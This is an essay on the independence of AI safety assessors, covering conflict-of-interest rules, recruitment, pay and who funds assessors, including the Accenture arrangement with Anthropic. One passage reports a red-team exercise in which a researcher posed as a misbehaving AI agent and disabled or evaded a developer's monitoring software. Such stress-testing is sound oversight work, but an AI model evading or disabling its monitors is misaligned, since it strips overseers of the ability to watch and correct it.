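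Assessors can evade a cooling-off period by informally agreeing to a job with a developer and starting it the day after the period ends. They can also consult for the developer, or work for one of its investors, without ever becoming its employee. A rule based only on when employment starts will miss these arrangements. A better rule would require assessors to report any approach from a developer that they don't turn down at once, and to leave the assessment if they want to pursue it.

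### Exclusion

Permanently excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would have deprived the field of METR, its best-known organisation. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she left in 2022 and founded METR on her own, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and that she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests. A reader could fairly wonder whether she would be too hard on her old employer, but a lifetime ban seems a silly way to deal with that concern.

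Exclusion makes sense when no milder measure would work. A current employee of the developer can't be an outside assessor of it, and nobody's pay should depend on the findings. The lead assessor is a harder case. If she has shares in the developer that she can't sell, someone else should have the job, because recusing her from the sensitive parts would leave her with almost nothing to lead.

A team can evade its own ban by calling the excluded person a consultant. AAHRPP wants organisations to ask consultants, as well as board members, about conflicts. If a consultant with a conflict takes part anyway, the organisation has to decide how to tell the board. Transformer is looser, exempting freelancers from its ban on shares but requiring them to disclose conflicts to their editor. Assessors need to settle their rules for subcontractors early, because they are most likely to subcontract work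 that needs the rarest skills, and the people with those skills often have the most ties. Subcontractors should fill in the same form as everyone else.

### What the existing rules cover

Assessors and lawmakers have combined these remedies in very different ways.

| Rule | Personal ties it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| METR's conflict statement | Any conflict | Mitigation where possible, and disclosure of the rest in the report |
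| Apollo Research's norms | A financial interest in the organisation evaluated | Recusal |
| SecureBio's principles | Potential conflicts relevant to the assessment | Disclosure |
| AEF-1 | Current work for the developer or a direct competitor, and other potential conflicts | Disclosure |
| EU scientific panel | A lack of independence from any AI provider | No seat on the panel |
| Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year rule | A recent auditor's move to a top post at the client | The accounting firm can't do the audit |

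METR's approach relies most on judgement. It told NPR that its recent policy balances "required skills and potential bias". This lets METR keep a rare expert whom a fixed rule would exclude. But an organisation short of engineers will be tempted to decide that the skill outweighs the bias, and readers can't check that decision unless they can see the reasons for it.

Apollo Research's rule is much easier to check but leaves out more, because it covers financial interests, which in the ordinary sense don't include hopes of a job, friendships or grudges. It is the only one of Apollo's four published rules on conflicts that concerns individuals. The others cover contingent pay, grants and investments from organisations Apollo evaluates, and work that would misrepresent its research.

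SecureBio builds on AEF-1. Under its own principles, SecureBio may not accept funding that depends on results or give developers any control over its research, and it must disclose other potential conflicts. A separate policy gives the details.

Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' conflict policy is about one. The comparison is unfair because AEF-1 also covers access, methods, the assessor's freedom to reach its own conclusions, and the handling of sensitive information. But he is right about two gaps.

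One gap in AEF-1 is that it sets no look-back period. It has a general clause requiring the assessor to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Read in good faith, that clause covers recent and prospective jobs, but people tend to answer only the questions on a checklist, especially on a busy team with a release date approaching.

The other gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor but does not bar the developer's rivals from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The heart associations treat a tie to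 the maker of a competing product as relevant, and AI assessors should do the same.

The EU's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose AI, has the widest rule. Article 68 of the AI Act requires its members to be independent of "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". Members must also publicly declare their interests. The independence rule covers ties to a developer's rivals as well as to the developer itself. Read literally, it also covers ties to any company that sells software with some AI in it, so it would exclude a professor who advises a maker of hospital scheduling tools. The code of practice for developers doesn't bar ties to rivals, so someone excluded from the panel because of such ties could still test a developer's model.

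### New laws

Most of the rules that bind AI assessors are voluntary, so the organisations that wrote them can relax them. Legislators have started to change this. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would employ assessors. AB 1405 creates a registry of assessors. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether developers should have to embed assessors, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

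Unlike a private policy, a public registry of where assessors worked before and after each assessment could let researchers look for the favouritism they have found among credit analysts and patent examiners. Journalists could also spot job moves that assessors had not disclosed.

The Frontier Act, proposed in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has called for a committee vote.

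Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that commission an assessment only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum. The same would happen with conflict rules. If a law copied AEF-1's employment question word for word, many people with other conflicts could truthfully answer "no". A good statute would cover recent jobs, pending offers, shares, and partners, and apply to rivals as well as to the developer under assessment. It would also name someone outside the assessing organisation who can ask for the evidence.

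### Five candidates

The differences between these rules are easiest to see in particular cases. Five more people, all invented, apply to join the 12-person team:

1. An engineer who left the developer eight months ago and still has shares that she can't sell.
2. A professor whose laboratory runs on a grant of free computing from the developer.
3. A nuclear safety engineer whose savings are in an index fund.
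4. A security specialist whose partner works for the developer.
5. A doctoral student, skilled at elicitation, with a job offer from the developer's main rival.

The table applies AEF-1, Apollo Research's recusal rule and METR's appearance test to them. METR's test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts would trust the result materially less.

| Candidate | AEF-1 | Apollo Research's rule | METR's test |
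|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee with shares | Joins, with disclosure | Stays out | Fails in a senior role, may pass in a narrow one |
| Professor with computing grant | Joins, with disclosure | Unclear | Depends on who decides about renewal |
| Safety engineer with index fund | Joins | Joins, on any sensible reading | Passes |
| Specialist with partner at developer | Joins, with disclosure | Unclear | Depends on the partner's job |
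| Student with rival's offer | Joins, with disclosure | Joins | Probably fails |

Only the safety engineer gets the same answer from all three, and even he might worry about a literal reading of "financial interest". A rough calculation should reassure him. Suppose he has $300,000 in the fund, 4% of the fund is in one large technology company, and a stake in the developer makes up a tenth of that company's value. His interest in the developer is

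$300,000 × 0.04 × 0.1 = $1,200

An expert whose broad index fund includes a $1,200 stake in a developer would lose $600 if a damning report halved the developer's value. Transformer's exemption for broad index funds is right in this case, though a fund that holds only AI companies would be different.

The rules differ most on the former employee. AEF-1 lets her do anything as long as the team discloses her ties, while Apollo Research's rule excludes her. METR's test applies to the assessment as a whole, so whether she can take part depends on her role and on who checks her work. She is also the only one of the five who could fill the post that requires experience inside a developer. The lead assessor should first look for an engineer who has left another developer and sold his shares. If there isn't one, she could answer written questions as a recused expert. As a last resort, the lead assessor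 could give her the post, but only for a narrow task on systems she did not build.

A professor whose laboratory relies on a developer's grant of computing may own no shares and have never worked in industry, so a form covering only those interests would miss his conflict. Yet his laboratory might have to close if the developer ended the grant. Apollo Research refuses miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates, and it would be strange to apply a looser standard to a person than to the organisation he joins. METR, however, uses free computing from developers. The most important considerations are when the grant comes up for renewal and who decides. If the developer has already committed three years of computing and can't withdraw it, the professor has little to fear from writing a harsh report. If a manager at the developer will review the grant next month, he should not assess that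 developer.

AEF-1's employment question doesn't help with the security specialist, because it covers only the staff themselves. How Apollo Research's rule applies to her depends on whether her partner's shares count as her own, which they should if the couple shares a household. At Transformer, a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not directly cover that company but may write about its competitors, with a disclosure. A similar rule would suit the specialist well. She would miss this assessment but could join the next one, and the team has a fair chance of finding another security specialist to replace her.

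Apollo Research's rule would not restrict the doctoral student, since he has no financial interest in the company under assessment. But he may gain from impressing the rival that has offered him a job. That could bias him, and the developer has an even stronger objection to showing unreleased models to someone who could be working for its main competitor within weeks. The lead assessor should ask him to choose between the offer and the assessment before he sees anything confidential. He may well take the offer, since it offers a career and the assessment lasts only 20 days. The team would then lose 20 of its 60 days of elicitation.

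## Recruiting and keeping assessors

If the doctoral student takes the rival's offer, the lead assessor has to find another elicitation engineer and may lose the next candidate to a developer too. This table shows what each group of possible recruits can do and what they would have to learn. The times are rough guesses and assume the recruit works alongside an experienced elicitation engineer.

| Source | What they bring | What they usually lack | Likely industry ties | Time to become useful |
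|---|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD graduates | Current methods, few commitments | Experience of a real assessment | Internships, hopes of a developer job | One to three months |
| University staff | Deep knowledge of one subject | Practice with the newest models | Computing grants, consulting | A few days for a narrow task |
| Government scientists | Knowledge of real threats, often a security clearance | Elicitation | Few commercial ties, but political pressure | One to two weeks |
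| Safety engineers from nuclear power and aviation | Skill at finding assumptions that could fail | Knowledge of how models behave | Very few | One to two weeks |
| Security testers | Practice at breaking into systems | Knowledge of how AI agents go wrong | Developers as past clients | About a week |
| Retired specialists | Long experience, no next job to protect | Recent tools | Old shares, old friends | One to two weeks |
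| Former developer staff | Knowledge of training and internal systems | Distance from the company | Shares, friends, hopes of returning | A few days |

Assessors already use several of these sources. Between March and June 2026, METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes and gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Hiring a contractor is fairly safe because the employer has already seen months of their work. A new graduate is a riskier hire, and might be better off working for a developer later in their career.

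Assessors should probably approach more retired specialists. A retired reactor inspector, for example, doesn't need to impress anyone. He may never have used an AI model, but he can learn enough in two weeks to judge whether a developer's safety argument is coherent.

Some employers want domain experts to lead the work instead of just advising engineers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, published the job advert *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* to find someone to design and conduct tests. CAISI recently changed its name to CAISSI, but most of its job adverts use the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute already has virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists as well as engineers on its chemical and biological team, according to its advert *Research Scientist (Biological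 Models), Chem-Bio*. For that job, it lists experience at a frontier developer, a public health body or a biotech company as an optional extra.

Job requirements can also exclude people an employer would like to hire. METR's job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* lists experience of official investigations into transport or chemical accidents as a bonus. But it requires applicants to understand how developers train frontier models and to have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish. Hardly any air accident investigator could meet both requirements. METR could hire one anyway and pair them with a security specialist.

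Former developer staff need the least training, but how they left matters. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Either would know a great deal that an assessor of OpenAI needs to know, but would also have an obvious grievance, so someone else should judge the results.

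### What the jobs pay

METR (2026) advertises a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for its technical staff, and is open to "much higher" pay for exceptional researchers. The cyberforensics job pays $402,048 to $578,583. An older METR advert, online in April 2025, offered $158,000 to $276,000, so the lowest salary METR now advertises for technical staff is above the top of that range. The jobs may not be identical, but pay for this work has risen fast.

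Governments pay much less. UK AISI offers £65,000 to £145,000 for its biological models post, and reaches those figures only by adding a "technical allowance" to civil service pay. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 at that level. Other public-interest employers in Britain pay even less. The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute in London, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year security testing post in June 2026.

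In the United States, NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200. The EU AI Office expects to recruit about 40 contract staff in 2027 if its budget allows, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Most of those posts share a function group and contract type with a job at the Commission's Joint Research Centre that has a basic salary of €4,449 to €6,445 a month, or roughly €53,400 to €77,300 a year.

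EU allowances make a large difference to some people's take-home pay. *The AI Office is hiring*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, calculated that a specialist with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels under the 2024 recruitment round would take home about €4,670 a month if they lived with a partner and had no children, and €6,170 if the couple had two children under six.

Frontier developers' pay is harder to compare because so much of it comes in shares. METR's *Careers* describes METR's base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". This claim is self-interested, but METR has to recruit from the same small group of people, so its range is a reasonable stand-in for a developer's base salary.

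### The cost of the invented team

These figures make it possible to estimate what the 12-person team would cost. A year has about 260 working days, so if everyone earns the midpoint of the advertised range, the salary bill for a 20-day assessment is

12 × midpoint × 20 ÷ 260

| Pay scale | Midpoint | 12 people for 20 days | 12 people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $394,332 | $364,000 | $4.73 million |
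| NIST | $159,493 | $147,000 | $1.91 million |
| UK AISI | £105,000 | £97,000 | £1.26 million |
| EU contract staff | €65,363 | €60,000 | €0.78 million |

This covers only salaries, leaving out pensions, taxes, computing, travel and preparation time. The METR scale is probably too generous for a statistician or a governance reviewer.

Paying assessors at METR's rates instead of NIST's would add about $217,000 to one assessment, a small sum for a government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a virus. But people with rare skills seldom want a 20-day job, so somebody has to employ them for the rest of the year. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Employing twelve people at METR's midpoint salary would take 47% of that budget, compared with 19% at NIST's.

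Even if an assessor matched a developer's base salary, it couldn't match the shares. In a general notice for job seekers first posted in 2023, METR described its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". Suppose a developer offers an engineer the METR midpoint plus $400,000 of shares a year. Paying the same amount in cash to all 12 members of the team would cost the assessor $4.8 million a year, more than doubling its salary bill. If the developer's value then triples before the engineer sells, the first year's shares are worth $1.2 million, compared with the $400,000 in cash that the assessor paid each team member.

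A nonprofit assessor has no shares to give its staff. A for-profit one such as Vals AI does, but if its customers are AI developers, the value of those shares could depend on keeping the developers happy. An assessor also can't give its staff shares in the developers they assess. Cash has the advantage that people can spend it straight away, which will appeal more to someone with a mortgage than to someone who expects an AI developer to triple in value.

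### What assessors can offer instead

Pay matters less to people who want access that no single developer could give them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its researchers also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and managed to disable or evade the monitoring software with modest effort. An engineer at Google might enjoy testing a competitor's monitoring this way, but couldn't do it while working at Google.

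UK AISI also advertises early access to several developers' models, plenty of computing and the chance to publish. Publication matters especially to academics, who will need a record of their work if they return to a university. ABC News reports that CAISI stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. This weakens CAISI's position in recruiting, because a biologist who spends two years there might leave with no published work from that time.

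A sense of mission also attracts people. METR, for example, tells applicants that they will help determine whether frontier AI threatens humanity. This appeal works best on people who already believe AI might be a threat, many of whom belong to the same social circles as the developers' staff. It could put off a nuclear engineer who thinks the idea is far-fetched, and who may be more interested in the technical puzzle of how a developer's safeguards could fail.

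### Secondments, fellowships and part-time work

Many experts would help with an assessment but don't want to leave their jobs. UK AISI's biological models post requires at least nine days' work a fortnight, which is impossible for most professors during term.

On a secondment, a university or public agency lends someone to the assessor for a fixed period and keeps their job open. UK AISI takes people on secondment, according to its *Careers* page, though their benefits may differ from those of direct employees. Secondees bring their lending employer's ties with them, so the disclosure form should list those ties.

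The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows how staff members' indirect ties to an AI company can cause trouble years later. According to the newspaper, a technology adviser to President Biden used a little-known law to hire staff who then pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff all had ties to a nonprofit that received funding from a major investor in Anthropic. These were policy jobs, not assessments, and a link through a nonprofit and its donor is weak, but an assessor who borrows staff should expect reporters to trace similar links.

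Fellowships are better for people earlier in their careers. NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) describes a post designing and evaluating AI agents, part of a programme that gives researchers laboratory experience and financial support. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported in March that CAISI had also invited outside AI experts to express interest in working with it.

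A part-time panel would suit the invented team best. METR already has advisers, research collaborators and "specialist partners" besides its staff. An assessor could keep a list of perhaps 30 biologists, statisticians and safety engineers who have completed their conflict forms and initial training, and pay each of them $5,000 a year to stay available. That would cost $150,000 a year before they did any work, about as much as one assessment at NIST's rates. The lead assessor could then assemble most of a team in days, after asking everyone whether their ties had changed.

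### Speed, visas and security clearance

The EU AI Office illustrates how slow hiring can be. Applicants for the 2027 posts had to submit a form by 8 September 2026 and register in a separate database. The Commission stores the forms and consults them whenever a post becomes vacant. Applicants who are a good match may then have to take a multiple-choice computer test and attend an interview, neither of which guarantees a job offer. The initial contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six.

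A slow hiring process might work for administrators, but an elicitation engineer could accept another job before it ends. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes an office "hobbled by the bloc’s bureaucracy", although it had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds.

CAISI used a faster method, direct-hire authority, when it advertised for someone to evaluate AI models of biology. This authority is available for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The agency doesn't have to rate and rank applicants, and everyone who meets the minimum requirements goes forward to the official who chooses. Some of those requirements are odd. Applicants can't use their education to qualify, and they need information technology experience that demonstrates, among other things, "customer service".

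Nationality rules vary just as much. The EU posts are open only to EU citizens, which excludes most of the people who have worked in Silicon Valley or London. UK AISI can sponsor visas for people of almost any nationality in technical roles. METR can probably sponsor an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, without the annual cap that applies to ordinary companies. That could matter more than a higher salary to a foreign engineer who has lost the lottery for capped visas.

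Security clearance rules can exclude foreign experts even when a generous visa policy would admit them. UK AISI's biological models post requires two levels of vetting. Candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years to get the first and around ten to get the second, Developed Vetting. A Canadian virologist who moved to London in 2023 could get a visa for a technical job at the institute, but might have to wait until around 2033 to qualify for this post.

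Some of these roles need clearance because the staff handle information that could help someone build a weapon. But an assessor can divide the work so that fewer people need it. Someone without clearance can test public models, check the statistics or build the software for running tests. Clearing part-time panel members long before anyone needs them would also be worthwhile.

### Testing candidates

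METR relies heavily on work samples when hiring. It usually uses some combination of a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. It pays candidates for the tasks and the trial, subject to visa and other restrictions. Its older general notice described one to three work tests, lasting from under 45 minutes to three hours, and ideally a trial of one to four weeks. A four-week trial would reveal more about a candidate than a two-day one, but few people with a job could do it.

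UK AISI also sets a take-home exercise, then has one of its experts discuss the answers with the candidate. Candidates can easily get an AI model to write a polished answer, so the discussion helps check that they understand it well enough to defend it.

Anyone CAISI hires for its biology post may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless they get written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own "needs and interests", among other things, which could make a new assessor reluctant to report something the agency would rather not hear. The trial period is also a lot to ask of someone leaving a permanent university job.

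None of these tests is quite right for an expert who has never worked with AI. A coding test would eliminate a virologist for lacking a skill that the elicitation engineers already have. A better test would take half a day, with pay, and use a public model:

1. Give her ten answers from the model to questions in her field. Some are fluent but wrong, and others are correct but badly worded. She marks them and explains why.
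2. Ask her to write three new questions and decide what counts as a correct answer before she sees the model's attempts.
3. Ask her to rewrite one question as a novice would put it.
4. Have her watch an engineer run the questions, then ask what the results do and don't prove.

The best candidates will notice mistakes that the model states confidently, and will say when a question is outside their expertise. It's a bad sign if a candidate trusts the model because it writes well, or decides after one silly error that it could never help anyone. Two people should mark the test separately, without knowing where the candidate has worked.

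Training can be short if it covers only what the experts will do. On the first day, they could use several models on problems from their own field. On the second, they could read records of failed test runs with an elicitation engineer and learn to tell whether the model lacked an ability or a tool was broken. On the third, they could help repeat an old assessment of a public model and compare their conclusions with the published ones. None of this requires non-public access, so it can start before the contract with the developer is ready.

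Training the hypothetical team's seven newcomers to AI for three days each would take 21 working days in total and cost about $13,000 at NIST's midpoint. It would also take some of the engineers' time.

### The appointment of Collin Burns

Recruiting a former employee of an AI developer can fail even after they accept the job. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on a Monday in April 2026. The White House had pushed him out by Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources.

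Accounts differ on why Burns was replaced. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Post's report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites sources who said that the Commerce Department simply chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

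If the Post is right, this probably wasn't an ordinary worry about bias. The reported objection was to Burns's work for Anthropic, but a general concern about industry ties would have applied to OpenAI as well. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration at the time.

A director can't easily stay out of every decision about one of the leading developers, so it was reasonable to ask whether Burns still had a financial interest in Anthropic and whether a deputy could handle its models. But somebody should have established this before he started, since his career was well known.

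Choosing someone from outside the industry didn't solve the problem either. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. The administration didn't disclose why. In November the centre still had no permanent leader. Other researchers at developers will have noticed that a new job at CAISI can disappear within a week, and they may want a written agreement about their past employment before they resign.

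### Keeping assessors

Assessors don't appear to publish turnover figures, so the evidence on retention consists of individual cases. In the best-known case, staff of Epoch AI, a research institute that has built a coding test with METR, left in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Measuring AI progress had given them knowledge that was also useful for speeding it up. UK AISI's careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, but these titles don't show where they went next. CAISI has also had departures and changes of director.

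These cases can't show whether assessors lose people faster than other employers. If each organisation published how many technical staff left every year and how many of them joined a developer within 12 months, it would be easy to find out. Readers could also use the second number to judge how seriously to take the risk that assessors go easy on future employers.

Even moderate turnover would hurt a small team. If each of the three elicitation engineers on the invented team has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three are still there a year later is 0.75³, or about 42%. An organisation that depends on three engineers should therefore be training a fourth.

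A ban on joining developers after an assessment would make assessors less tempted to please them, but it would also make the job less attractive. There seems to be no research on how many applicants for AI assessment jobs such bans deter. A ban will put off some people who saw the job mainly as a route into a developer, and losing them may do no harm. But it will also put off honest people who don't yet know what they'll want to do in three years.

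The assessor can pay departing staff while they wait to join a developer. Six months' leave at the midpoint of METR's salary range would cost about $197,000 per person, which adds about 17% to the salary cost of someone who stays for three years. This is expensive, but cheaper than matching a developer's shares, and the assessor pays only when someone leaves. The assessor could also help departing staff find work at another assessor, a university or a government, where they wouldn't have to wait.

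A ban costs some people much more than others. A retired inspector or a professor with a permanent post loses almost nothing by promising not to join a developer for a year, but a 27-year-old elicitation engineer might lose several hundred thousand dollars in shares. So a long ban makes most sense for the people who judge results and write conclusions, and the assessor can often fill those posts with people who never wanted to work for a developer. For engineers who only run the tests, a shorter ban with paid leave is more realistic, provided someone else decides when elicitation has gone far enough.

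## Who pays the assessors and who controls their access

Paid leave, retainers and good salaries all need funding, and the wrong funder can make carefully chosen assessors less independent. Suppose the lead assessor of the invented team finds 12 people who own no shares in the developer, have no friends there and don't want to work there, but their employer gets 60% of its income from that developer. If they write a harsh report and the developer hires someone else next year, several of them may lose their jobs, yet all 12 could truthfully leave their conflict forms blank.

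An assessor may depend on a developer for fees or free use of its models, or on donors who own part of the developer. Almost every assessor also hopes the developer will invite it back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Several assessors refuse any payment that depends on their findings. This is a sensible rule, but it covers only the current contract. As an invented example, suppose an assessor charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for four more years. If a harsh report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected cost of writing it is

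0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million

That is more than the fee for the report itself, although nothing in the contract links pay to findings.

### Fees from the developer

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the assessor, as companies pay their accountants. Apollo Research generally asks clients for "fair market value" and wants its field to model itself on larger, well-established industries. An assessor that charges fees can hire more engineers when it has more work, without first persuading a donor.

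Apollo was initially funded by charitable grants, including $1,535,480 in June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission, because it expected more demand than a nonprofit could serve. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI coding agents.

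Apollo is looking first for customers at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, so a developer it assesses could also be a good sales prospect. Its published conflict rules rule out miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, but they don't mention selling products to them.

Apollo has reserved one of the three seats on its board for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" over assessors, was the first to take the seat. But one director may not be able to stop the other two from treating a valuable client leniently.

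Andrew Freedman, who wants governments to license assessors, told CNBC that assessors who rely on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". There is no evidence that Apollo has done so. Credit rating agencies, which also take fees from the companies they rate, have faced the same suspicion for decades.

### How many clients an assessor needs

Accountants limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client. Their international ethics code requires extra safeguards when a listed company accounts for more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, and the British standard sets a 10% limit for listed clients.

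An assessor with *n* clients who pay equal fees gets 1/*n* of its income from each. It needs at least seven clients to keep each one's share below 15%, since six would provide 16.7% each. To keep each share below 10%, it needs at least 11, because ten would provide exactly 10% each.

There are few leading frontier developers. Only five of the companies that signed the White House accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI) are known mainly for building or running frontier models rather than selling chips. An assessor that worked for all five would still get 20% of its income from each. Chinese developers would lengthen the list, but few are likely to show unreleased models to an American assessor.

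The assessor can make up the difference with other income. If a share *d* comes from elsewhere, each client provides (1 − *d*)/*n*. To stay below a limit *t*, the assessor needs

d > 1 − nt

| Equal developer clients | Each client's share with no other income | Other income needed to stay below 15% | Other income needed to stay below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | More than 55% | More than 70% |
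| 5 | 20% | More than 25% | More than 50% |
| 7 | 14.3% | None | More than 30% |
| 11 | 9.1% | None | None |

So a small specialist that works for three developers would need to get most of its income from donors, governments or other kinds of client. A rule based on fees alone would favour a huge consulting firm, which could easily meet either limit.

A client that provides little of a firm's revenue can still be very important to the people who handle its account, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen showed. It earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, yet Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts.

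### Accenture and Anthropic

In the AI industry, Accenture passes the fee test but still has a serious conflict of interest. Anthropic chose it as an embedded assessor in September 2026, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

Accenture says it has about 9,000 clients and annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add only $200 million a year, about 0.3% of that revenue.

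Accenture's other work gives it a commercial interest in Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture agreed in December 2025 to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Anthropic's Claude models by businesses. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) says that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards didn't work, its parent company would be in an awkward position with customers.

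Anthropic tells businesses that its partnership with Accenture will help them "use AI safely with confidence", so Accenture is checking a claim that it also helps to sell. NPR found that neither company acknowledged this potential conflict in its press release about the embedded assessors. Accenture responded to NPR's questions by pointing to the press releases.

The arrangement still has advantages. Faculty has tested models for leading developers, and few other firms could assemble a large team this quickly. Direct payment also lets the work start before anyone has agreed on a better system. Anthropic is paying directly for now, but says that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

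Accenture made a similar sales agreement with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. The OpenAI agreement makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's success, but gives it a reason to avoid any finding that would put businesses off AI in general.

The AI Evaluator Forum requires embedded assessors to have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture can't meet this condition unless it stops either assessing Anthropic or selling Claude. At a minimum, it should publish how much Anthropic pays for the assessment and keep anyone who sells Claude from influencing the assessors' pay or promotion.

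### Donations and free computing

METR takes no fees and relies mainly on donations. CNBC reports that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. At the midpoint of METR's advertised salary range, its 25 technical staff would cost about $9.9 million a year, so $71 million would cover their base salaries for roughly seven years if every donor paid in full and METR spent the money on nothing else.

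With that much money, METR can investigate a developer without charging it, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. It can also choose research that no developer would pay for. The objection to relying on donors is that they have interests too.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both statements can be true because METR bars donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers, which doesn't rule out donations from investors who aren't employees.

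METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round.

A donor's stake in an AI developer can be worth far more than the donation. Someone who gives an assessor $5 million and owns $500 million of a developer's shares (both invented figures) would lose $10 million if a damning report cut the share price by 2%. That donor would have a motive to pressure the assessor, but there's no evidence that METR's donors have done so, and many of them give because AI frightens them. METR also has dozens of donors. It would be easier to judge how much each one matters if METR's website listed amounts as well as names and identified donors with large investments in developers.

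METR's findings don't settle the matter. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding alarmed people who worry about AI, but it could also make the shares more attractive to investors.

METR uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer should provide the computing for an assessment of its own model, but free computing for the assessor's other projects is closer to a gift.

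An assessor can include that gift when it calculates its dependence. Suppose it has $20 million of donations and receives free computing worth $2.5 million from each of two developers. Each developer then provides

$2.5 million ÷ $25 million = 10%

of its resources, which is too much under the stricter limit, although neither has paid it a cent. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for some of the public models it uses. It can't buy access to unreleased ones.

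### Governments, pooled funds and insurers

Government institutes don't need to sell anything to developers or please investors. They can also employ people with security clearances and share secret intelligence with them. But the US centre has a budget of only $10 million. Ministers can also cut an institute's budget, replace its director or suppress an embarrassing report. A government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign ones may not be neutral either.

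Governments can also pay private assessors, as the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office do with METR. But neither source of money gives METR the right to enter a developer's offices, so an assessor can be financially independent of developers and still need their permission to do its work.

In a pooled fund, all the developers pay into one account and somebody else chooses the assessors, so no developer could cut off an assessor by cancelling a contract. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, ten times the US centre's budget.

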